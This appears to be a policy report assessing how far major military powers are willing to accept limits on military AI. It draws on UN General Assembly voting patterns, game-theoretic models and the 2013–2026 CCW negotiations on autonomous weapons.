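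The assumption that governments' costs are independent is also doubtful, because cheaper chips, or a war in which drones do well, can make building more attractive to every government at once. Baliga and Sjöström expect the spiral to survive such shared shocks if governments still differ enough, but their proof that talk helps assumes independence. The model also allows only one decision, while real programmes take years and rivals can respond to what they see. That could help restraint, since a government need not rely on a single guess. For large spenders, the model is therefore a fair argument for continuing to talk, but it gives little reason to believe any particular speech.

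### How much a vote should change an estimate

An observer can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to revise an estimate of a state's willingness after seeing it take some action. The revision depends on how much more often willing states take that action than unwilling states do. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Take 1,000 imaginary states, of which 300 are willing to accept limits. On a General Assembly resolution, willing states vote yes 95 per cent of the time and unwilling ones 80 per cent, because a yes vote commits them to nothing. That makes 285 yes votes from willing states and 560 from unwilling ones. The chance that a state voting yes is willing is therefore 285 out of 845, or about 34 per cent. Written out, the rule is:

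(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 0.34

Suppose negotiators propose a binding deadline for finishing a treaty, and that willing states accept it 60 per cent of the time and unwilling states 5 per cent. The table treats each act separately, starting each time from a 30 per cent chance that the state is willing.

| What the state does | Willing states | Unwilling states | Chance that it is willing |
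|---|---|---|---|
| Votes yes | 285 | 560 | 34% |
| Votes no, abstains or stays away | 15 | 140 | 10% |
| Accepts the deadline | 180 | 35 | 84% |
| Refuses the deadline | 120 | 665 | 15% |

A yes vote barely changes the estimate of a state's willingness, while any other vote cuts it by two thirds. Large majorities vote yes in the actual votes on military AI, so most of those votes reveal little about willingness. Refusing the deadline is weaker evidence than accepting it, because 40 per cent of willing states also refuse, perhaps because they dislike the date.

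Five yes votes would raise the estimate to about 50 per cent if each were a fresh decision. But a ministry that has supported a resolution once will often send its delegates the same instructions the next year, and the later votes then add almost no new information.

### Hiding behind another state's veto

Accepting the deadline is strong evidence only because unwilling states seldom do it. Under a consensus rule, they may do it more often. A government that is sure another state will object can support a deadline, or a whole treaty, without risk of being bound by it. If this led unwilling states to accept the deadline 30 per cent of the time instead of 5, an acceptance would raise the estimate only to 46 per cent.

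A reluctant government can benefit from supporting a draft treaty even if it is not certain that another state will veto it. If the treaty would do it 100 units of harm and the blame for blocking it would do 10, supporting the draft is the better choice whenever the chance that someone else blocks it is above 90 per cent. If several reluctant governments rely on each other to block the draft, it could pass by accident, but they would probably consult each other beforehand.

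The autonomous-weapons talks show how hard it is to detect whether states are hiding behind another's objection. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Military Powers Stymie Ban* (2021) mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing most of the CCW's parties from opening negotiations in December 2021. A year later Acheson (2022), in *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW*, a commentary for the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, complained that a single delegation, Russia, had overridden the vast majority. The other three may have softened, or they may have had less need to object because Russia was objecting. The decisions facing the two meetings were not identical, which further weakens the comparison, and neither account shows that any state was hiding behind Russia.

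An objection can reveal more about a state's position than support does. A state that speaks against a draft that another state has already blocked takes blame it could have avoided, so it probably does oppose the draft, although it may also be helping an ally or seeking a concession on something else. The best test of whether the supporters mean what they say would be for the blocking state to withdraw its objection. If it doesn't, observers can watch what a government does in a forum without a veto, or how it treats the details of a text that might pass.

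### Negotiating with the capital

So far this report has treated each state as a single player with one set of preferences. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) describes negotiation as a game on two levels. Diplomats bargain with each other at the first level, and each government needs approval at home at the second, from a parliament, an army, a ministry or the public. Putnam calls the agreements that would get this approval the win-set, and two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. Governments that are not democracies can also need approval at home. In 1930 the Japanese military had a special role in deciding whether Japan would ratify the London Naval Treaty.

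A small win-set makes agreement less likely, but it can also help in bargaining. Diplomats who can say that they would love to accept a proposal but "could never get it accepted at home" may obtain better terms. During the talks on the Panama Canal, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty, a real constraint that was also convenient for the US side.

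Putnam separates voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break its word, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot get the agreement approved. Outsiders may be unable to tell which has happened, and a clever negotiator may present a voluntary defection as involuntary. A delegate's claim to have no instructions, such as the one Russia's delegation reportedly made in Geneva, raises the same problem. The claim may be true because ministries at home are still arguing, or the government may have withheld instructions so that the delegate cannot agree to anything. A single claim of this kind is weak evidence either way, but it becomes harder to believe if the government has had months of notice or if the same delegate has instructions to propose detailed changes to the text.

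Governments can also feign reluctance. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, publicly resisted foreign demands that his government stimulate the economy. Privately he favoured the policy, and he let other leaders push him into it because he might not otherwise have got it past his opponents at home. A defence minister who wanted limits on autonomous weapons but faced hostile generals might do much the same, and outsiders would consider that government unwilling until it signed.

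### When openness makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a reason for caution about asking states to prove their willingness by being open about their programmes. In its model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

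Armstrong and colleagues' formulas can be used to calculate the risk of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1 whose capabilities are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 2. The risk is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both know both capabilities. Teams that discover they are nearly level cut safety to get ahead. The risk falls when teams learn that they are far apart, but not by enough to offset this.

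The result depends on the assumptions. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent under full openness and 78 per cent under private knowledge. The model also assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck and found that public information about capabilities is less dangerous than private information unless small leads are nearly decisive. They recall that Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Openness might have slowed that race. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a state that is behind and not very capable uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

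These models are about capability, and a government can say which rules it would accept without showing how good its targeting software is. They also assume a race with one prize, which fits a search for superintelligence better than drones that many armies can field. Still, proving willingness often requires some disclosure. *Decoding Intentions*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists tension between transparency and security among the drawbacks of costly signals. Willing and unwilling states may therefore both refuse to open their laboratories for security reasons, so a refusal is weaker evidence of unwillingness than it looks.

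### Evidence from weakest to strongest

An act is stronger evidence of willingness when an unwilling state would lose more by doing it. The evidence about a large spender therefore ranges roughly from the weakest, speeches, to the strongest, changes to its programmes.

| Evidence | What it costs an unwilling state | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches | Almost nothing | Honest and dishonest states say the same things |
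| Votes on resolutions | Perhaps some friction with allies | A yes vote creates no legal duty |
| Bargaining over text | Concessions it may have to live with | Another state's veto can make concessions safe |
| Ratification | Legal duties and political effort at home | The treaty may forbid nothing the state wants to do |
| Changed programmes | Weapons, money or a military lead | The weapon may have failed, or the work may continue elsewhere |

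A state's conduct in negotiations is better evidence of its willingness to accept limits than its votes are, because negotiations deal with specific terms. Dropping an exception for a weapon the government favours reveals more than voting for ten resolutions, provided that the text under negotiation has a real chance of adoption.

How much ratification reveals about a state's willingness is debatable. Baliga and Sjöström treat any arms treaty without an enforcing authority as cheap talk. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, discusses how institutions can still matter by creating commitments and serving as costly signals. Which view fits better depends on the treaty. Yoder argues that an arms control agreement reassures a rival only if its terms favour that rival, since a hostile state would gladly sign one that favoured itself. A state with a large AI budget would therefore reveal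 much more by ratifying a ban on developing autonomous weapons than by ratifying a duty to supervise them.

Changes to weapons programmes rank highest as evidence of willingness because a state that makes them gives up some of the advantage that a limit is meant to remove. But governments cancel weapons for many reasons. When the Pentagon's Replicator programme ended, its work had moved to another office, so an observer who looked only at closed programmes would have mistaken its end for restraint.

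## General Assembly resolutions on military AI and who votes for them

Since 2023 the UN General Assembly has voted on three series of resolutions about military AI, covering autonomous weapons, AI in the armed forces generally, and AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. All have passed by large margins. Because a yes vote commits a government to so little, refusals to support a resolution are more informative. Since 2025 the states refusing have included the United States, which accounts for a third of the world's military spending.

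### What the resolutions ask for

Austria sponsors the yearly resolution on autonomous weapons, and its main request has become stronger over time.

- In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report. Human Rights Watch counted 58 submissions from more than 73 countries, and another 33 from the ICRC and civil society groups.
- In 2024 it called for informal consultations in New York, the first talks on the subject to include all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*.
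- In 2025 it called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing their draft elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", as summarised in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.
- In October 2026 the First Committee asked the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" for these weapons. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, quotes this wording.

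These resolutions all request reports or talks, and none limits any weapon. Even the 2026 text leaves open what the negotiations should produce, because an "instrument" can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. A government that wants only guidelines could therefore vote for it. The United States and Russia have both said they prefer guidelines, yet they voted against it. Løvold reports that they also prefer open-ended discussions to negotiations, which may explain their votes.

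These texts come closest to law in the preamble. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. This restates duties most governments already accept and adds no new ones.

The Netherlands and South Korea sponsor the resolutions on "AI in the military domain", the UN's phrase for military AI as a whole. Resolution 79/239 of 2024 led to the Secretary-General's first report on the subject. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* lists that report among the main developments of 2025. The next resolution, 80/58 of December 2025, arranged three days of informal exchanges in Geneva.

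The sponsors deliberately kept their aims modest. In November 2025 the Dutch delegate told the First Committee that they wanted to move step by step and did "not presume a fixed endpoint", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatically generated record. A government can therefore support the resolutions without having decided whether it wants any rules.

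Mexico proposed the newest resolution, on AI in nuclear command and control, in 2025. Command and control is the equipment and procedures that leaders use to learn of an attack, decide what to do and send orders to their forces. The Arms Control Association reports that many experts, including former military officials, fear that false or corrupted data could lead an AI-assisted system to prompt a hasty launch. The Assembly demanded that, until states eliminate nuclear weapons, "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems.

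This is the only one of the three series in which the Assembly has asked particular states to observe a limit on how they use AI. The request is only a recommendation, although the Assembly used the word "demanded".

### Four years of votes

The First Committee votes in October or November, and the full Assembly usually votes in December. The totals below give votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order. The percentage is yes votes as a share of the states voting in the committee.

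| Subject and year | First Committee | Yes share | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164–5–8 | 93% | 152–4–11 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 161–3–13 | 91% | 166–3–15 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 156–5–8 | 92% | 164–6–7 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | 163–5–9 | 92% | – |
| AI in the military domain, 2024 | 165–2–6 | 95% | 159–2–5 |
| AI in the military domain, 2025 | 163–5–5 | 94% | 167–5–5 |
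| AI in nuclear command and control, 2025 | 115–8–44 | 69% | 118–9–44 |

The latest 2026 vote count on autonomous weapons is the committee's. The full Assembly had begun adopting security resolutions by 4 December, when China's state broadcaster reported in Korean that a Chinese resolution on peaceful uses of technology had passed (CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026)).

Most of the change in the number of yes votes comes from attendance. In 2025, yes votes for the resolution on autonomous weapons rose from 156 in the committee to 164 in the Assembly. But the number of states voting also rose, from 169 to 177, so the whole increase could have come from delegations that missed the earlier vote. Similarly, the rise from 156 to 163 between the committee votes of 2025 and 2026 does not show that the campaign for a treaty won over seven governments. In all four years, between 91 and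 93 per cent of the states voting were in favour.

Support did not fall over those years, even as the request grew from a report to treaty-style negotiations. Hardly any governments dropped out, although those that were only being polite might have done so as the request became more serious. The vote alone cannot show whether the supporters are sincere or whether they vote yes because they know any negotiations would take place in the CCW, where each party has a veto.

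Fewer states show support when doing so takes more effort. By September 2026 Automated Decision Research counted just over 70 states backing the draft text in Geneva as a basis for negotiations, well under half the number that voted yes in New York a month later. Part of that gap exists because many UN members do not belong to the CCW. The Dutch and South Korean text had 63 co-sponsors in November 2025, when 163 states voted for it. Co-sponsoring takes only the press of a button, but many states that were willing to vote for the text did not add their names to it.

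Members can also vote on single paragraphs, which lets them support a resolution while rejecting parts of it. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, a list compiled by a disarmament monitoring group, includes eleven such votes on autonomous weapons. In the full Assembly, the least popular operative paragraph received 138 votes in favor, with 5 against and 14 abstentions. The whole text received 26 more votes in favor, but 20 more states took part in that vote.

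The nuclear resolution did much worse than the others. According to the United Nations, nine states voted against it in the full Assembly: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of them are among the nine countries generally believed to have nuclear weapons, which are the states that would have to obey the resolution. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against it.

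A government that votes no may still intend to keep people, not software, in charge of launching missiles, but refuse to let the Assembly make demands about its nuclear forces. France, the United Kingdom and the United States gave a joint explanation of their votes on this text, although they disagreed on the other two. The voting pattern suggests that support for a limit on AI falls when the limit is specific and the states it applies to are easy to identify.

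### How nine large spenders voted

The next table covers the nine military powers whose budgets were compared earlier. The 2023 and 2026 columns show committee votes, and the 2025 columns show votes in the full Assembly. For 2023 and 2025, "for" means that a state was not listed as opposing or abstaining, so an absent state could appear as a supporter. "Not against" means that only the opponents are known.

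| State | Autonomous weapons, 2023 | Autonomous weapons, 2025 | Autonomous weapons, 2026 | Military AI, 2025 | Nuclear command, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | For | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Not against | For | Not against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| India | Against | For | Not against | For | Not against |
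| United Kingdom | For | For | Not against | For | Against |
| France | For | For | Not against | For | Against |
| Israel | Abstained | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| South Korea | For | For | Not against | For | Not against |
| Turkey | Abstained | Abstained | Not against | For | Not against |

The United States made the most important change. In 2025 its delegate told the committee that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", according to UN Transcripts. The delegate warned that the resolution on military AI could lead to global governance with central control over American forces, and called attempts to decide the future of AI at the UN a gross violation of national sovereignty. The resolution's operative result was a three-day meeting and a factual summary, so the United States was objecting to where the talks might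 lead. In the same speech, the delegate welcomed discussions outside the UN with other countries.

The American delegate also raised a narrower legal objection, that international human rights law did not belong in the text. India agreed, arguing that humanitarian law alone governs armed conflict, but it abstained on the two paragraphs concerned and voted for the resolution as a whole. The United States could have done the same, which suggests that its main objection was to the UN's involvement.

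The United States now often votes no on other subjects too. At the same meeting in November 2025, it said that it had broken consensus on a resolution about environmental rules in arms control, which passed by 170 votes to 1. On 29 October 2026, the day of the vote on autonomous weapons, it alone opposed a resolution on illegal trade in small arms that 178 states supported. The committee had adopted that resolution without a vote every year from 2022 to 2025, according to the Japanese news report *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (日本時事新聞, 2026). An American vote against an AI resolution is therefore probably weaker evidence of the government's views on AI than the same vote by a government that rarely opposes resolutions.

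Israel also moved toward opposition, abstaining in 2023 and voting against in 2025 and 2026. Computer Weekly lists India among the five opponents in the 2023 committee vote, with Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia, but by December 2025 India was neither opposing nor abstaining, even though the text had become stronger. One possible reason is that the 2025 resolution sent the work back to the CCW, where India can block a result it dislikes.

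China's votes have depended on the subject. It supported the resolution on military AI, which proposed only an exchange of views, and abstained on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2025, when a treaty was a more likely outcome. In October 2026 it was not among the five opponents: the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. Løvold does not name the nine abstainers, so China may have voted yes, abstained again or not voted. A yes vote would be a significant change, since China would have formally supported negotiations in a body where the treaty's supporters could hold it to that position.

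Russia has opposed every text in the three series. Its delegate told the committee in 2025 that the resolution on military AI promoted an exclusively Western approach and exaggerated the risks. He also complained about the cost of the Geneva exchanges. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, report that a cash shortage at the UN made delegations consider expenses carefully that year. But the secretariat's estimates for the exchanges total $77,600 for interpreters, documents, two staff members' travel and a sound technician, so money probably mattered little to Russia's decision.

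Governments that make nearly the same complaint can also vote differently. The 2025 resolution on military AI used the phrase "responsible application", and Russia, Iran and Mexico all objected to the idea of responsible use. Russia said the idea rested on criteria unknown to humanitarian law. Iran called it ambiguous and feared that a few countries would use it to restrict everyone else's technology. Mexico said that members had not yet agreed what "responsible" meant. Russia voted against the resolution, Iran abstained, and Mexico voted for it.

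Mexico and Egypt voted for the resolution but wanted more from it, above all on human control. India also voted for it, but wants to keep human rights law out, while Mexico wants firmer language to apply to armies. If the Assembly ever moved from exchanging views to drafting a rule, the 94 per cent majority would probably shrink, because its members would have to choose between these positions.

### Votes weighted by military spending

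In the committee vote of October 2026, 163 of the 177 states that voted, or 92 per cent, supported negotiations on autonomous weapons. The result looks very different if votes are weighted by military budget. The Assembly's vote of December 2025 is the best one for this calculation because the UN named all the opponents and abstainers. SIPRI's spending estimates for 2025 give the following shares.

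| Group in December 2025 | Share of votes | Share of world military spending | Share without the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| For, or not voting | 93% | At most 46% | At most 83% |
| Against | 3% | 41% | 15% |
| Abstaining | 4% | At least 13% | At least 2% |

The United States, Russia and Israel spend $1,192 billion, almost all of the opponents' total. Belarus and Burundi spend too little to change the percentage, and SIPRI has no usable figure for North Korea.

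The abstainers' 13 per cent covers only China and Turkey. Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland and Saudi Arabia also abstained, and the Polish and Saudi budgets are large. Including all five would probably move four or five percentage points from the supporters' row to the abstainers'. The supporters' row also includes the 16 UN members that did not vote and a few places outside the UN, such as Taiwan, that SIPRI includes in its world total. The supporters' true share is therefore somewhat lower than the table shows.

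In October 2026 the opponents again accounted for 41 per cent of world military spending, since the only state to leave the group was Burundi. China's vote makes more difference because China accounts for 12 per cent of that spending, though it has only one vote in 177. The supporters' share was still less than half if China abstained, but rose to as much as 58 per cent if it voted yes.

Without the United States and China, supporters hold up to 83 per cent of the remaining military spending, which is much closer to their share of the ordinary vote, and Russia provides most of the opposition. The United States and China therefore account for most of the difference between the nearly unanimous Assembly vote and the divided spending shares.

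The opponents' large share of world spending is recent. The main opponents in the 2023 committee vote were Russia and India, which account for about 10 per cent of world spending at 2025 levels. Two years later the opponents' share was four times as large, although their number had risen only from five to six. Nearly all of the increase came from the United States switching to a vote against.

By the same method, the states that opposed the 2025 resolution on military AI accounted for 41 per cent of the spending, because the same three large spenders were among them. France and the United Kingdom joined those three in opposing the resolution on nuclear command and control, so its opponents accounted for about 47 per cent of the spending, although they cast 5 per cent of the votes.

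These sums use total military spending, not spending on AI. If AI spending is more concentrated in the United States than military spending is, as seems likely, the opponents' share of it would be larger than 41 per cent. The supporters' budgets also do not measure how much spending a treaty would cover, because states that have voted for the resolutions on autonomous weapons, such as France and the United Kingdom, could still refuse to ratify a particular text.

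If every supporter joined a treaty on autonomous weapons and every opponent stayed out, the treaty would leave out states with at least two fifths of the world's military spending. If China also stayed out, it would leave out more than half. More yes votes from small states would not change these shares much, because their military budgets are too small.

### Why the UN's civilian AI bodies cannot fill the gap

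In August 2025 the Assembly created two UN bodies on AI through resolution 79/325, which confines both to the non-military domain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is to assess research on the technology, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others discuss policy.

Members have kept to this boundary. On 25 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a draft on AI governance that would affirm the UN's role in discussing non-military uses. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the European Union raised objections before the vote, which was 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions.

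A text limited to civilian AI won 43 per cent of the votes, while every text on autonomous weapons or on AI in the military domain has won more than 90 per cent. The texts asked for different things, and states often find it easier to support a short meeting on a subject than a lasting role for the UN. The gap therefore probably does not mean that governments are keener on rules for armies than on rules for businesses.

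The boundary is awkward because the same technology is used on both sides of it. Suppose a company sells one language model to a hospital and an air force. Under its mandate, the panel could examine how reliably the model summarises medical records, but not how reliably it summarises reports about possible targets. The panel's findings on the model's general weaknesses might still help a defence ministry, but no UN scientific body has the task of applying them to war.

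### Three days of talks in Geneva

The exchanges that the Assembly ordered in resolution 80/58 took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. They were the first UN meeting on military AI as a whole, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). The Assembly opened them to all member and observer states, the ICRC, regional organisations, academics, campaigners and companies. Just Security reports that China and Russia attended and that the United States was the most notable absentee.

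The delegates raised many familiar risks but argued mainly about where governments should discuss military AI next. Most states wanted a new UN process open to every member. Many favoured an open-ended working group, which any UN member may join and which usually meets over several years. Some thought such a group would achieve more if it kept to a few topics, such as building confidence between rivals or designing responsible systems.

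Russia set two conditions for a new dialogue. Decisions had to be made by consensus, and all the big powers had to take part. Taken literally, the second condition would let the United States prevent talks by not coming. Russia also called the Responsible AI in the Military Domain summits, which the Netherlands began in 2023, "destructive". The organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

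China supported a new UN process and used the American absence to accuse Washington of weak oversight of its AI companies. This support committed China to little at this stage, since nobody had yet settled what a working group would discuss or how it would make decisions. But China attended and argued for more talks, which is some evidence that it sees a benefit in them. The American absence is clearer evidence of Washington's view of the UN than of its view of limits on military AI, because a government could reject the forum and still accept a rule negotiated elsewhere.

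The meeting could not take decisions. The UN's disarmament office was to write a factual summary for the First Committee, and any new body would need another resolution. That same week, the UN's disarmament research institute opened a centre on AI, peace and security in Geneva, and Kenya announced that it would host the next summit in the series the Netherlands started, in Nairobi in April 2027.

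The timing made the sponsors' next step difficult, because the First Committee would vote in October and the CCW's parties would not decide the future of their talks on autonomous weapons until November. Many states wanted to know that result before committing to a working group on military AI. Small delegations also had reason to wait, because they already struggled to staff UN groups on cyber security, outer space and biological weapons.

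In November the CCW's parties agreed to keep talking but made no firm commitment to binding rules, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The committee had already held its autumn votes, so governments that had waited for the outcome in Geneva would have to take a proposal directly to the full Assembly or hold it until the committee's session in autumn 2027.

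They would also have to choose how a working group should make decisions. Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might make Russia and the United States more willing to take part, because each could block any outcome it disliked. A group that decided by majority could finish a text without them, but states with 41 per cent of the world's military spending might then ignore it.

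## The autonomous-weapons talks in Geneva, 2013 to November 2026

The CCW talks in Geneva are a harder test of governments' willingness to accept limits than a General Assembly vote in New York, because delegates are arguing over words that could end up in a treaty. A government that insists on deleting a phrase shows which limit it objects to. But any state can block a text under the consensus rule, so a government can also back strong language with little risk of ever having to obey it.

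### From informal meetings to a draft

In 2013 the CCW's parties asked their chairperson to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then replaced these meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which began work in 2017. The group's chair drafts a report after each session and the parties adopt it by consensus, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2025). One government can therefore block even a summary of the group's conclusions.

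In 2019 the parties agreed on eleven guiding principles. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* picks out two of them: the law of armed conflict continues to apply, and humans must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. Responsibility is a weaker demand than control. An army can hold a commander responsible by putting him on trial after an unlawful attack, even if nobody could have stopped the attack while it was happening.

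At the review conference of December 2021, most parties wanted to open negotiations, but a few military powers objected. The talks continued, and the United Nations (2022) list of participants for the following year includes China, India, Israel and Russia, although attending does not commit a government to anything.

The group's 2023 mandate, its first to run for three years, was to formulate elements of an instrument. It left the nature of the instrument open, so governments that wanted a treaty could work on the same paragraphs as those that wanted guidelines. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands in Geneva, says the parties wanted the work finished before the end of 2025 if possible, and by the November 2026 review conference at the latest. The Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, chaired the group and kept revising a single draft, which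 delegates called the rolling text.

According to UNODA, UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended in 2023 that states conclude a binding treaty by 2026. That was almost impossible under the group's timetable, which gave it until the end of 2026 just to list what an instrument might contain.

### The two-tier approach and meaningful human control

The two-tier approach combines bans with restrictions, but its supporters disagree about which weapons to ban. Human Rights Watch would ban those that by their nature operate without meaningful human control and those that target people. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), proposed a narrower ban on the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, including any whose effects their users cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. Attacks with such weapons are already unlawful, so governments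 would give up very little by accepting this ban.

The second tier depends on meaningful human control, the idea that people must understand and influence an attack enough for the decision to be theirs. A button press is poor evidence of such control, because an operator who approves fifty targets an hour may not be checking any of them. The draft used a more flexible phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and listed measures to achieve it.

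Suppose an army wants to send an autonomous drone against tanks on a mountain road. Under the draft's measures, a commander might limit the drone to one stretch of the road, two hours and at most three strikes. The drone's software could not significantly change the mission by learning during the flight, and either the crew could switch the drone off in time or it would disable itself. A person in the chain of command would assess whether the attack was lawful, but nobody would need to approve each strike.

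"Context-appropriate" lets the amount of control vary with the setting. It also leaves each army to judge its own circumstances, so two armies could apply very different standards while both claimed to comply. The draft introduced the measures with "should" rather than the stronger "must". One measure was to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects". Read literally, that would rule out attacks on soldiers, but Human Rights Watch and other campaigners still wanted an explicit prohibition.

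Two paragraphs could have affected weapons programmes more directly. Under one, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except for the few needed for training and developing countermeasures. The other required states to take the rules into account when designing and developing autonomous weapons, as well as when using them.

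In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that an earlier version of this draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, as Automated Decision Research records. France was among the 42, but the United Kingdom was not, according to *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, a notice from the campaign group Article 36. The countries submitted their statement again to the parties' annual meeting that November. The meeting lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

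### What the report of September 2026 left out

The group finished its work at a session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to United Nations records, the chair said the group adopted the report on 4 September, while Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. The dates differ because the chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline.

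The table compares some wording from the December 2025 draft with the final report. Its last column relies on Human Rights Watch's summary of the deletions and, for the definition, on *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of a leading international law journal.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stages covered | Rules "must be taken into account in the design, development, and use" | No reference to design or development |
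| Ethics | "due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference to ethics |
| Which law applies | "international law, in particular IHL" | International humanitarian law only |
| What counts as one system | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components | A combination of weapons and components "operating together" |

Deleting design and development from the text probably matters most to a state with a large AI budget. Its government could then more easily accept the elements while its engineers built whatever they liked, as long as its armed forces later used the results lawfully. Limiting the text to humanitarian law removes human rights law, which the United States and India had also objected to in New York.

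The new definition is arguably wider than the old one. EJIL: Talk! gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station was not functionally integrated with it under the old definition, but the two may well be "operating together" under the new one. The chair told delegates that the change made no real difference. EJIL: Talk! doubts this, and suggests that states might now have to legally review equipment that is not a weapon.

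The definition also gained a phrase about engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The December 2025 draft had specified that a weapon still counted if someone used it only to injure people or destroy objects. The new wording is based on what a system can do, so a drone that could kill should still count when an army uses it against an empty radar station, but a device that can only jam or disable machines may not.

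Some of the deleted safeguards were new. In its 1 September statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to keep provisions for making these weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. None of those four words appears in the December draft, so supporters of stricter rules had strengthened the text during 2026 but lost those gains in the last week. On ethics and development, by contrast, the final report was weaker than what the group had already drafted.

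The December draft opened with a statement that the group had "provisionally found consensus" on its wording, and that nothing was agreed until everything was. A government could therefore accept a paragraph without committing itself to it. The objections that led to the removal of the paragraphs on ethics and development came when the text was about to become the group's formal report. Some governments may have changed their minds in between, but the timing is also consistent with governments having accepted the language only while it was provisional.

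### The closed session

Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on the changes. The Washington Post reached the same conclusion based on documents and three people who knew about the talks. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the Post reported that the two countries forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets chosen by AI. Both the Post and Human Rights Watch list deletions on ethics, predictability and reliability.

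*美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese-language digest on the Phoenix news site (凤凰网), summarizes the Post's account of how this happened. The UN's cameras were off and civil society observers had left. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and small delegations could not keep up with the edits. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, also citing the Post, reports that the edits continued for about 15 hours.

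Small delegations may therefore have agreed to changes they had barely had time to read. At three in the morning, a team of two or three people may not notice that a reference to development has been deleted. Governments that send large legal teams may still be acting in good faith, since a government that expects a text to bind its forces one day has good reason to send lawyers.

Before the group adopted the report, Turkey's delegate called the elements a solid basis for work under a future mandate and offered to join the consensus on a "clear understanding" about them, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. This is only weak evidence that Turkey would accept a treaty, because a government that attaches an understanding to its consent can let a text pass and later dispute what it agreed to.

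### Proposals for the next mandate

Human Rights Watch called the report significantly watered down but a sufficient foundation for a treaty. It counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 CCW parties, or 55 per cent of the membership. The review conference, due to meet from 16 to 20 November, had to decide what the group would do next.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the fastest timetable, with 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee handling the issue, circulated a slower plan. Løvold reported that it provided for 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, with a draft protocol at the end.

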